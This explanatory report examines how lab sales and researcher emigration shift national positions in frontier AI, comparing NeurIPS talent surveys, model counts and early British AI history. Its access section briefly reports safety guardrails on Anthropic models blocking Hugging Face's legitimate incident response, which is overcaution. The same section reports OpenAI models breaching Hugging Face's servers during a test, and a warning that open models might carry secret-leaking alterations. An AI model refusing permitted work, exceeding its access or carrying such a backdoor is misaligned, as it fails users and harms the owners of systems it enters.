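# How the sale of AI labs and the emigration of AI researchers change a country's position in frontier AI

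## What is a country's position in frontier AI, and how can people and companies change it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the research that produces them. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models or is trying to. Only a few countries have labs near the top, but many more educate the people who work in them. Strong researchers often end up working for foreign firms, and promising companies often end up owned by them. How much the home country loses depends on what has moved. This is easiest to see by following a single team.

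Suppose universities in country A train twelve machine-learning researchers. Country A now has people who could build a frontier model, and it has probably paid for much of their education, but it has no model and no control over where they go next.

A start-up in A then hires all twelve, and they train a model. A's position is now at its strongest. The wages, taxes and any profits stay in the country. The company's directors answer to A's courts, so A's government can negotiate with them or, in an emergency, give them orders. Team members also spread what they know by supervising students and occasionally leaving to start other companies nearby.

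Next, a firm from country B buys the start-up, but the team stays in A. A keeps the jobs, the income tax, the students and the chance of later spin-offs, and any founders and investors who live there receive their share of the price. But A loses control, because the buyer now owns the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and decides what the team does next, who may use the results and whether the office stays open. The team's work may improve, since a large buyer can supply far more computing power than a start-up could rent.

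Finally, the buyer moves the twelve to B. A loses their wages, their supervision of students and most of the chance that one of them founds something in A. It keeps the papers they published and whatever the sellers reinvested at home. It also has a group of expatriates in B, some of whom may come back. People in A can probably still pay to use the team's models, as long as the firm offers them there and B's government allows it.

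The sale transferred control of the lab in a day but didn't change the activity in country A. The relocation then removed that activity, and had little effect on control because A had already lost it. People who object to the sale of a lab are therefore worried about a different loss from people who object to a brain drain, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

### What training a frontier model requires

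A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and longest phase of training, computers adjust the parameters step by step so that the model gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text, code and images. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, receives feedback and comes to favour the approaches that worked. Training a model takes researchers, data, capital and compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models.

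The French company Mistral is an example of the quantities involved. It says its largest model, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active at a time. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, citing foreign news coverage, reported in *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) that training used 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months, or roughly 5.8 million chip-hours. It also reported that Mistral had raised €3 billion in September 2026. According to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), the cluster draws 10 megawatts, which Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

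That cluster is small by world standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put global AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as the unit), with growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even if each of Mistral's newer chips does the work of two or three H100s, the company trained Europe's leading model on less than a thousandth of the total. The same report counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though the count doesn't reflect their size. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips inside them.

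Researchers matter because they decide how to use compute. They can make a very large model affordable to run by designing it to activate only a twentieth of its parameters at a time. Mistral says its staff also raised Large 4's score on a test of coding agents from 28% to 41% with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Careful work on data can achieve even more. Stanford HAI cited OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters, and credited pruning, the removal of duplicates and better selection of the training material. Skill can therefore replace some compute, but not all of it. If a country keeps all its researchers but can't give them chips, they will build smaller models or leave.

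### The four parts of a national position

Compute limits what a country can do in frontier AI, but data centres stay in place when researchers leave. Lab sales and researchers' departures can instead change where researchers come from, where they work, who owns the lab, and who can use its models.

**Origin** is the country where a researcher was educated. The surveys in this field define it by the first university degree, so it may differ from the country of birth or citizenship. Selling a lab or emigrating doesn't change the origin of anyone who has already graduated, so a country's share of researchers by origin changes only as new cohorts graduate. That share indicates what the country's universities can supply, but it is weak evidence of what the country can build.

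**Place of work** is where the researcher works now. It can differ from origin for a large share of researchers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, 57% of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had first degrees from China, but only 41% worked there. The place of work determines who collects the income tax, who can hire the researcher next, and which students learn from them.

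**Ownership** determines who has final control of a lab. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent, so its British staff count towards Britain's workforce while its models count as American. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, sorts models by the country of the organisation behind them and lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash under the United States. A country can also gain a lab of its own without buying one. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and they set it up as a French company in April 2023. The experience they had gained at these American-owned firms helped make this possible.

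**Access** is whether people, companies and public bodies in a country can use a model, and on whose terms. A country can lose access even when no researcher emigrates and no lab is sold. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order forced the American lab Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers went without them for almost three weeks, as Nolan recounts.

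The companies that own AI models limit access to them, as governments do. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using two of Anthropic's models, but safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so they switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They could do this because Z.ai's model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

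Stock argues that nobody can cut off access to weights once they are public. This is true of copies that customers have already downloaded, but later versions might not be released, and running a trillion-parameter model still takes a lot of hardware. Stock also warns that Chinese open models might face export controls in future, or might carry alterations that leak a company's secrets. He sells a competing product, which gives him an interest in making these warnings, but the worry about export controls follows from his own argument, because a country that relies on downloaded models depends on somebody continuing to release them.

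Governments often discuss these questions as "sovereign AI", meaning AI capability that a state can keep using and directing without another state's permission. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam, divides the subject into layers, from research and data to infrastructure, models, applications and regulation. A country can be strong in one layer and dependent on other countries in another. According to the brief, Britain is in this position because its excellent research helps build capabilities for overseas businesses while its public services buy foreign systems.

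The brief compares this with vaccines. AstraZeneca's manufacturing in Britain gave the country some resilience in 2020, when other governments restricted exports, whereas a foreign supplier can interrupt an AI service remotely and immediately. Britain has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms that may improve its access, but they are non-binding, and ai@cam points out that Britain could do little to enforce them if a partner failed to deliver.

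ai@cam recommends domestic control of certain critical functions, for example in national security, and a mixture of foreign and domestic supply elsewhere, rather than building everything at home. That seems sensible for a country of Britain's size, but it leaves open the hard question of whether a state with no labs of its own can still get good terms from foreign ones.

### Three routes by which the position shifts

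The sale of a lab is the most visible way a country's position changes. The buyer gets the company's shares, and with them its intellectual property and staff contracts. Ownership changes on the day the deal closes. Access to the models may change later, when the buyer decides where and to whom to offer them, and the staff's place of work may never change.

A firm can also make a deal mainly to get another company's staff. In an acquihire, it buys a small company for this purpose. In a licence-and-hire deal, it licenses the company's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. The original country may then still have the lab as a legal entity, with its name and existing model weights, but the people who could train the next model work for another firm. Those people can stay in the country, though, if their new employer opens an office in the same city.

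A country's position changes most slowly through the moves of individuals, such as a graduate who takes a job abroad or an experienced researcher who comes home. One such move rarely shows up in any ranking, but thousands of them produce gaps like the one between the share of AI researchers who come from China and the share who work there. These moves are also the easiest to reverse. A returnee, someone who studied or worked abroad and then went back, may bring knowledge that the home country could not have taught.

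These routes affect each other. A foreign-owned lab can attract researchers who would otherwise have emigrated, and can later lose some of them to local start-ups, which may themselves be sold. ai@cam warns that British AI companies may pass to overseas owners or relocate if they don't have enough customers at home. Its example is Tract, an AI company that closed after two years. Tract's founders blamed a British market they found small, fragmented and resistant to change. Tract is only one firm, and it shut down rather than moving or selling, so it better illustrates the shortage of customers than the risk of sale or relocation.

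How much a country loses by any of these routes also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. If a team leaves a country but its model weights stay, the weights soon become outdated, so the country needs to keep the ability to train a successor.

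### Where countries stand in late 2026

The strongest public models are American. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On a different benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, finance and biology, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so this difference doesn't affect a ranking of countries. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States.

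China ranks second overall and first in open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first reached each leading open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be larger.

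Other measures give a wider gap. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in late October with harder tasks and more private test questions, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, again Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Developers may have been tuning their models to the older public tests, or the new science tasks may expose a real weakness. Either way, it is safe to say that Chinese models are some months behind, but any more exact figure depends on the measure used.

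The two countries also differ in how many companies they could lose without changing their position. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese firms have competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul's piece is commentary and most of these firms are not at the frontier, but the sale or collapse of any one of them would barely alter China's position. Losing Mistral would change France's position far more.

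France ranks third by leading model because of one company, Mistral, as Saillofest (2026) reported in October in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*. It is some way behind the United States and China. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) found that the preview version was the best model from outside those two countries, but that it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. On 29 October, Mistral reported better results for the finished version, including a narrow lead among open models on one coding index. Six days later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have notable labs, according to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

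No British-owned model is ahead of Mistral's. But British universities supply frontier labs with researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where some of the people behind the Gemini models work. Ranking countries by their leading model leaves out both the universities and DeepMind's London staff.

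## How is a country's position measured, and what does each measure miss?

Most published figures on AI talent come from the author lists of one conference, NeurIPS. The think tank MacroPolo analysed the 2019 and 2022 conferences before it closed in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, took over the project and published results for the 2025 conference in September 2026. The Economist had studied the same conference six months earlier.

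These surveys record each career in a few entries, which can't describe some careers accurately. He Kaiming took a first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate in Hong Kong, then joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. The lab's paper on residual networks is, by Nature's count, the most cited research of this century. He Kaiming is now a professor at MIT and a scientist at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). His country of origin is China in any survey. But when the paper appeared he was working in China for an American-owned lab, so classifying him by workplace and by the lab's owner would give different countries. Anyone classifying him by employer today would have to choose between two.

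### How the author surveys work

Carnegie took the 5,823 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and traced where their 25,677 authors had studied and where they worked. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that the data came from OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. AI coding tools processed the histories and people checked the results. This produced complete career histories, from first degree to current employer, for 10,280 researchers, about 40% of the authors (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026).

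Carnegie could use these careers to calculate a country's retention rate, which is the share of researchers with first degrees from that country who work there now, whatever they did in between. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and went back to China, so a survey of this kind would count him as retained. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree in California and went home would count as an American-origin researcher working in China.

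MacroPolo had used the same definitions but gathered the careers from LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, which was slow and kept its samples small. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, it picked 175 papers at random for 2019 and 186 for 2022, then traced all their authors (675 for 2019 and 867 for 2022). It put the margin of error at 7 percentage points. A random sample of 186 gives almost exactly that margin, so MacroPolo seems to have calculated it from the number of papers rather than authors. This was the cautious choice, because co-authors often work at the same university and so aren't independent evidence of where researchers work.

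Carnegie's sample is twelve times the size of MacroPolo's last one, and chance alone should move its percentages by only about a point. A larger sample doesn't correct for bias, though. If Carnegie could trace only authors who had completed their profiles, and staff at company labs complete theirs less often than doctoral students, the sample contains too many academics.

The group counted as elite in these surveys has also grown. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, while the acceptance rate stayed between a fifth and roughly a quarter. A country's share can therefore fall even if none of its researchers leave. The American share of authors fell between 2022 and 2025, but if the share of authors roughly matches the share of papers, American institutions produced at least 60% more NeurIPS papers in 2025 than in 2022.

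### What the 2025 figures add up to

A country's share of authors by place of work is the share from that country who stayed, plus the share who came from elsewhere. The first part equals the country's share by origin multiplied by its retention rate. The Carnegie Endowment's figures are enough to separate the two.

| NeurIPS 2025 authors | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share by origin | 57% | 13% |
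| Retention rate | 69% | 89% |
| Origin × retention (percentage points) | 39 | 12 |
| Share by place of work | 41% | 34% |
| Arrived from elsewhere (percentage points) | about 1 | about 23 |

Between 95% and 99% of the people in China's 41% took a first degree in China; the published figures are too rounded to be more exact. In the United States, about two-thirds came from abroad. The Economist found a similar result in its own sample, where roughly 35% of authors at American institutions had an American first degree and about the same share had a Chinese one.

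A high retention rate matters less if the country has few graduates to retain. If the United States kept all its own graduates, its share of the authors would rise by only 1.4 percentage points, while China's would rise by almost 18 if it did the same. America's position depends on foreigners continuing to arrive and stay, which the retention rate for its own graduates does not measure.

The retention rate is also easily confused with the share by place of work. 凤凰网's headline reports that nearly 60% of top researchers have Chinese first degrees and that 41% ultimately stayed in China to work. As the article makes clear, the 41% is a share of all authors worldwide. China keeps 69% of its own graduates, but a hurried reader of the headline would conclude that it loses more than half of them.

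"Place of work" is slightly misleading too, because it includes places of study. The MacroPolo figures in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cover people "studying or working" at an institution. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford therefore adds to the American share, even if the student has already accepted a job in Shanghai.

### The 30:1 ratio between China and the United States

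Carnegie also reported that the balance of talent flows between the United States and China was 30:1. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a story from the New York Times, summarized this as "only one in China made the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States. Carnegie calculated the ratio by dividing the number of Chinese-origin researchers who were in the United States in 2025 by the number of American-origin researchers who were in China. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how many researchers moved in a given period, although both wordings suggest it does. Some of the Chinese-origin researchers may have arrived in 2024 and others in 2004.

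The ratio of researchers working in each other's countries can favor one country even in a year when more researchers move to the other. Suppose 1,200 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States and 40 American-origin researchers work in China, a ratio of 30:1. Over the next year, 100 of the 1,200 go home, 60 new ones arrive from China, and two Americans move to China. That year 102 people moved to China and only 60 moved to the United States, yet the ratio is still about 28:1. Returnees hardly affect the ratio because a Chinese-origin researcher who goes home leaves the larger group but doesn't join the smaller one, which includes only people with American first degrees.

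Carnegie reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a "net loss" of 1,729 for China. These figures are differences accumulated over whole careers, rather than moves made in 2025, and they cover only the researchers in the sample. The American share of the 10,280 people sampled is about 21 percentage points higher by place of work than by origin, a difference of about 2,160 people. The Chinese figure works out in the same way.

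A second problem is that China has far more graduates to send. The survey has 57/13, or about 4.4, Chinese-origin authors for every American-origin author. Dividing 30 by 4.4 gives roughly 7, so a Chinese-origin researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin researcher is to work in China. Combining Carnegie's totals with The Economist's 35% suggests that about 21% of Chinese-origin authors are in the United States and about 3% of American-origin authors are in China. The imbalance is still large, but the adjusted figure is a better guide to how attractive each country is to the other's graduates.

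The fall from 46:1 in 2022 is also weak evidence of a real change. MacroPolo's sample that year contained about 400 Chinese-origin authors, of whom some 175 worked outside China. Even if all 175 were in the United States, a ratio of 46:1 means the sample had at most three American-origin researchers in China. If it had three, and so 138 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, one more American in China would have lowered the ratio to 34.5:1.

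To measure movement, analysts have to follow the same people from year to year. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, does this for authors and inventors in AI and found that the number moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017. But the accompanying chart shows net flows, so part of the drop could come from more people leaving.

### Why surveys of the same conference disagree

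The Economist randomly selected 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and traced almost 4,000 authors. Its retention rate for China (68%) and its share of authors of American origin (12%) are nearly the same as Carnegie's. But it found that 51% of authors were of Chinese origin, compared with Carnegie's 57%.

Chance explains some of the difference between The Economist's result and Carnegie's. By MacroPolo's method, a sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about 4 points, so The Economist's figure could be anywhere from 47% to 55%, which isn't quite enough to explain the whole difference. The way each team chose its authors may account for the rest. A researcher with five accepted papers was about five times as likely to appear in The Economist's sample as a researcher with one, whereas Carnegie seems to have counted each person once. (Carnegie's total works out at 4.4 authors per paper and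 The Economist's at more than six, as expected if many people wrote several papers.) Authors with the most papers tend to be senior professors, who are probably less likely than their students to have trained in China. The two teams also used different sources for people's careers. By either count, China supplies about half of the authors or more.

In another count, which needed no sampling, The Economist sorted the accepted papers by the country where the lead author is based. It found 2,152 in China (37%), 1,810 in the United States (31%), 244 in South Korea, 230 in Britain and 210 in Germany. This was the first year China had come ahead of both America and Europe. The lead author is usually the person who did most of the work, and often a doctoral student, so the count favours countries with many students. It also leaves out everyone else on the paper, so if a student in Beijing leads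 a project with three colleagues in California, the whole paper counts as Chinese.

Small changes of wording can turn one measure into another. The Economist wrote that about 37% of top researchers work in Chinese organisations. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* changed this to 37% who are "based in China". The two measures agree for most researchers, but someone at Microsoft's Beijing lab is based in China and works for an American organisation. Counting rules also differ. For the 2025 conference, AI World counted every affiliation that appears on a paper, so a professor who also works for a company counts for both. MacroPolo would have assigned that professor to whichever institution supplied the email address.

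A similar difference probably explains why Carnegie's own publications give different figures for where NeurIPS 2022 authors worked. In December 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang, citing MacroPolo's study, wrote that 42% worked at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. Nine months later Carnegie China gave the shares as 46% and 27%, or 46.4% and 27.1% in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Sampling error can't be the reason if both pairs come from the same 867 authors. Dropping the people whose workplace was unknown would normally raise both percentages, but the Chinese share fell.

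MacroPolo recorded two countries for each job, the one where the person worked and the one where the employer had its headquarters. Counting by headquarters would move Google's researchers in London and Microsoft's in Beijing into the American total, which would raise the American share and could slightly lower the Chinese one. The newer figures show this pattern, which suggests that Carnegie counted by headquarters, though it may have recoded the data in some other way. If it did count by headquarters, the newer 2022 figures describe ownership and aren't comparable with 2025 figures that go by location. The American share fell by 8 points in three years on the older figures and by 12 on the newer ones, and China moved into first place on both.

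Regional labels cause a similar problem. MacroPolo included Hong Kong in China and kept Britain separate from Europe. Carnegie describes Oxford as a European institution, so the 60% retention rate it reports for Europe may include Britain.

### Who is missing from the conference

Counts of NeurIPS authors miss many of the people who build frontier models, because they no longer publish. The Economist notes that American talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, while China's culture of open models encourages publication. Chinese academics may also have more to gain from a paper at a top conference, since promotion can depend on it. These factors would all make China look stronger at NeurIPS than it is in frontier AI as a whole.

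MacroPolo's method for ranking institutions gives each NeurIPS paper one point, divided equally among its authors' institutions. A lab that tells its staff to keep their results private will therefore fall in the ranking even if nobody leaves. This could partly explain why Google ranked first in 2022 but Peking University ranked first in 2025. The institutions that rank highest for NeurIPS papers are also mostly not the ones that train the leading models. Companies without academic partners produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and universities on their own produced one.

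A few analysts have tried to study the labs' staff directly. The Economist examined 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. This is well below the 35% it found among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, but the GPT-5 list included marketing, design and management staff. A leaked list reportedly identified half of the researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab as being from China. Neither list is a fair sample of American labs, and their results differ too much to correct the conference figures with any confidence.

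The choice of threshold also matters. MacroPolo treated researchers with ordinary accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of the field, and those the conference invited to give talks as the top 2%. For 2022, it traced all 955 authors in the smaller group, so there was no sampling error. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for them. A country that produces many good researchers can overtake a rival in the top 20% well before it does so in the top 2%.

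Other sources count a broader group of people. Digital Science, a data firm, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. But Stanford HAI, whose data cover authors and inventors, reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. These findings conflict if "talent" has its ordinary meaning, but both can be correct about the groups they counted, which depend on how recent, how prominent and how closely related to AI a person's work must be. Population also affects the comparison. China still trails the West per head, and Switzerland and Singapore lead Stanford HAI's per-head ranking.

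Citations can be used to judge quality without relying on one conference's reviewers. MacroPolo chose not to use them because survey papers collect citations easily and some groups of authors cite each other to raise their totals. It also found that citation-based studies tend to give China a larger share, especially when they include papers with few citations. America and China are closer at the very top, with 46 and 41 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2024 respectively, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026).

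Job profiles on sites such as LinkedIn can cover engineers who never publish. Analysts identify AI workers by job title or listed skills, take their country of origin from the education section, and infer a move when their location changes. These data are useful for tracking people between companies and cities, and can show a change within months, while a conference survey may take years. But some people exaggerate their skills, forget to update their profiles or don't have one. LinkedIn closed its Chinese service in 2023, so comparisons within Europe, where many professionals use the site, are more reliable than comparisons with China.

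### Counting models, and the case of Google DeepMind

A government that cares about what its labs can build might prefer to count models. The best-known list is Epoch AI's, which Stanford HAI uses for the AI Index. Epoch AI's staff use their judgement to choose "notable" models, looking for advances in the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong.

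Those totals are uncertain. They come from a copy of the list made on 12 February 2026, and the web page for the same chapter gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models. Epoch AI also keeps adding models to past years, so counts from different editions of the AI Index can't be compared reliably. Within the 2026 edition, which uses a single version of the list for every year, the American count fell. Comparing its total of 50 with the 40 that the previous edition gave for 2024 would instead show a rise.

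Stanford HAI credits Britain with only one model, even though Google DeepMind is based there. Its rule is that a model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it is at an institution based there, so a model can count for several countries. Its separate ranking of organisations lists DeepMind's work under Google, which has twelve models for 2025. Read literally, the country rule should give Britain every one of those twelve that has an author at DeepMind in London. Britain's total of one suggests that the list treats most of DeepMind's authors as belonging to an American institution, just as Epoch AI's capability index credits Gemini to the United States.

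Britain's count for 2025 therefore depends heavily on who gets the credit for Google's twelve models:

| Credit for Google's 12 models | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| To the United States only | 1 | 50 |
| To Britain only | up to 13 | 38 |
| To both countries | up to 13 | 50 |

The British figures are upper limits, because Google may have developed some of the twelve models without DeepMind and Britain's one model may already be among them. Still, Britain would rank third in the world with 13 models, well ahead of South Korea, whereas with one it is level with Hong Kong. Crediting both countries is a reasonable way to describe where the work takes place, since staff on both sides of the Atlantic build Gemini. Only the first row is suitable for judging who controls the models. Recording the workplace and the headquarters separately, as MacroPolo does, would avoid the problem, but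 model lists generally don't do this.

A model at the frontier also counts the same as one well behind it when notable models are simply counted. France had only one notable model in 2025, but by October 2026 Mistral had moved it to third place among countries ranked by their best model. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead measures how capable each model is. It estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. A country's position is then usually the score of its best model. This is probably the best single measure of how close a country is to the frontier, but it does not distinguish a country with one strong lab from a country with ten. It also omits models that labs keep private.

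None of these model measures directly shows whether people in a given country can use models that others have built. The closest measure is Stanford HAI's record of how developers released each model. The most common method in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models, was an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's or a partner's servers. However, the record doesn't show which countries each supplier serves.

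### Combining the measures into one ranking

Composite indices combine many indicators into a single score, usually by putting them on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. Stanford HAI publishes one for AI, the Global Vibrancy Tool, which includes model releases by country. The weights in such an index are a matter of opinion, and different weights can change which country ranks first.

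An imaginary index could combine just two indicators, notable models in 2025 and lead authors at NeurIPS 2025, and give the leading country 100 on each. The United States would score 100 for models and 84 for authors, and China would score 60 and 100. With equal weights, the United States would lead by 92 to 80, but China would lead if models had less than about 28% of the weight. South Korea would score 11 with equal weights and Britain would score 6, but Britain's score would rise to 18 if it got the credit for Google's models. The order of these two countries therefore depends on a decision about DeepMind that few readers of the final ranking would know about.

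Adding up scores also implies that one strength can make up for another. A country with many excellent researchers could rank highly without owning a lab or having assured access to foreign models. Separate indicators are more useful for decisions about a sale or a brain drain. According to Fudan University, the AI Index itself keeps the layers of AI sovereignty separate, and talent is one of them. The table below separates the four parts of a national position that sales and departures can change.

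| Measure | Origin | Place of work | Ownership | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS author surveys (MacroPolo, Carnegie, The Economist) | Yes, by first degree | Yes, including places of study | Only if headquarters are recorded separately | No |
| NeurIPS lead authors by country | No | Yes, one person per paper | No | No |
| Active researchers (Digital Science) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Job profiles | Often, from listed education | Yes, including moves | Partly, through the employer's name | No |
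| Notable models by country (Stanford HAI, Epoch AI) | No | Partly, through authors' institutions | Partly; unclear for foreign-owned labs | Partly, through the type of release |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | No | Yes, by the developer's country | No |
| Composite indices | Depends on the indicators | Usually, mixed with other things | Rarely as a separate item | Rarely |

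## Why did early British and European AI research not produce large home-owned AI companies?

The surveys of conference authors go back only to 2019, so for earlier decades this section relies on historical evidence about what researchers invented, who paid them, and where they went next.

For most of the period from 1950 to 2012, no country had a large company that made most of its money from AI. Dozens of American AI start-ups opened in the 1980s, and most failed. Symbolics, which sold computers designed for AI programs, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. But the United States had rich organisations that could support the research until it became profitable, such as the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, AT&T's Bell Labs and later Google. The question is therefore why American firms so often made money from European ideas.

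### Turing, Michie and an American computer

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a written conversation. He was then at Manchester, where the engineering firm Ferranti was turning the university's computer into a product. Ferranti delivered its first machine in February 1951, a few weeks ahead of the first American rival. Britain therefore started with the theory, the hardware and a home-owned manufacturer, but Turing died in 1954 without leaving an AI research group.

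Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, started an AI research centre at Edinburgh in the 1960s. His colleagues built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, and wrote a programming language, POP-2. Geoffrey Hinton, who arrived as a doctoral student in 1972, told Galanos (2024) in an interview that Edinburgh was the only well-funded AI centre in Britain. Even so, about 40 researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory.

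Edinburgh wanted to import a PDP-10 from the American Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), mainly for the software. The big American labs wrote their programs for the PDP-10, and British researchers without one couldn't run or build on them. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was also receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an opinion.

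### What Lighthill argued

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and four replies to it. Lighthill had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He divided AI into advanced automation (category A), computer models of the brain and nervous system (category C), and a bridge between them, "building robots" (category B). He thought A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, but B had failed, and without it there was no single field of AI to support. He expected automation to become part of engineering, and brain models to move towards psychology and neurobiology.

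Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among *n* options at each of *r* steps faces *n*^*r* possible sequences, or about 590 trillion for 30 options and ten steps. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only two steps further in the same time. Lighthill found that programs did well when people had given them a lot of knowledge about one narrow problem, such as working out a molecule's structure from laboratory data, but that general-purpose programs did badly. The best chess programs played about as well as a decent county club player.

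Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research. He argued that it had produced the programming languages and concepts used in the rest of AI, and that its researchers were working on ways round the combinatorial explosion. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely sided with Lighthill and thought AI was taking credit for techniques that others had invented. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh defended AI mainly as a way of studying the human mind. Michie objected that Lighthill hadn't asked the leading Americans for their views. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing a theory rather than a sensible field in themselves. McCarthy noted in a separate review, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that Lighthill named many researchers but cited no specific papers.

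Hinton says he basically agrees with Lighthill. Researchers such as McCarthy claimed that logic and symbols could do everything, but they couldn't on any computer that people then expected to have. Lighthill also correctly considered it unrealistic to expect general systems with large stores of knowledge before 2000. If he made a mistake, it was to treat the failure of the methods of the time as a reason to stop thinking of AI as a field.

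The report caused confidence in AI to collapse among British academics and funders, and recovery took almost a decade. Edinburgh broke up Michie's department and left him with a small unit. Longuet-Higgins had already moved to Sussex with his group. Hinton remembers only one faculty job in AI in the whole country, and his friend Mark Steedman had to take a post in psychology instead.

But Britain was behind before any of this happened. Sutherland, who was defending the field, wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories and showed little sign of catching up. He advised against spending as much as £1 million at once, because there were too few first-class people to spend it on. He wanted to send young researchers to MIT and bring them back, recruit some Americans, and buy a PDP-10. Michie firmly rejected this picture of British research, but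 he agreed about the computer and estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's.

### Prolog, Alvey and ESPRIT

Edinburgh did get its American computer, and one of the most successful European contributions to AI, the logic-based programming language Prolog, ran on it. Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel created Prolog in Marseille in 1972, drawing on Robert Kowalski's work at Edinburgh. The programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer. For example, given that Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Cat's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, Prolog can name Cat's grandparent without instructions on how to look. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues at Edinburgh produced a version for the PDP-10 that was fast enough for serious use.

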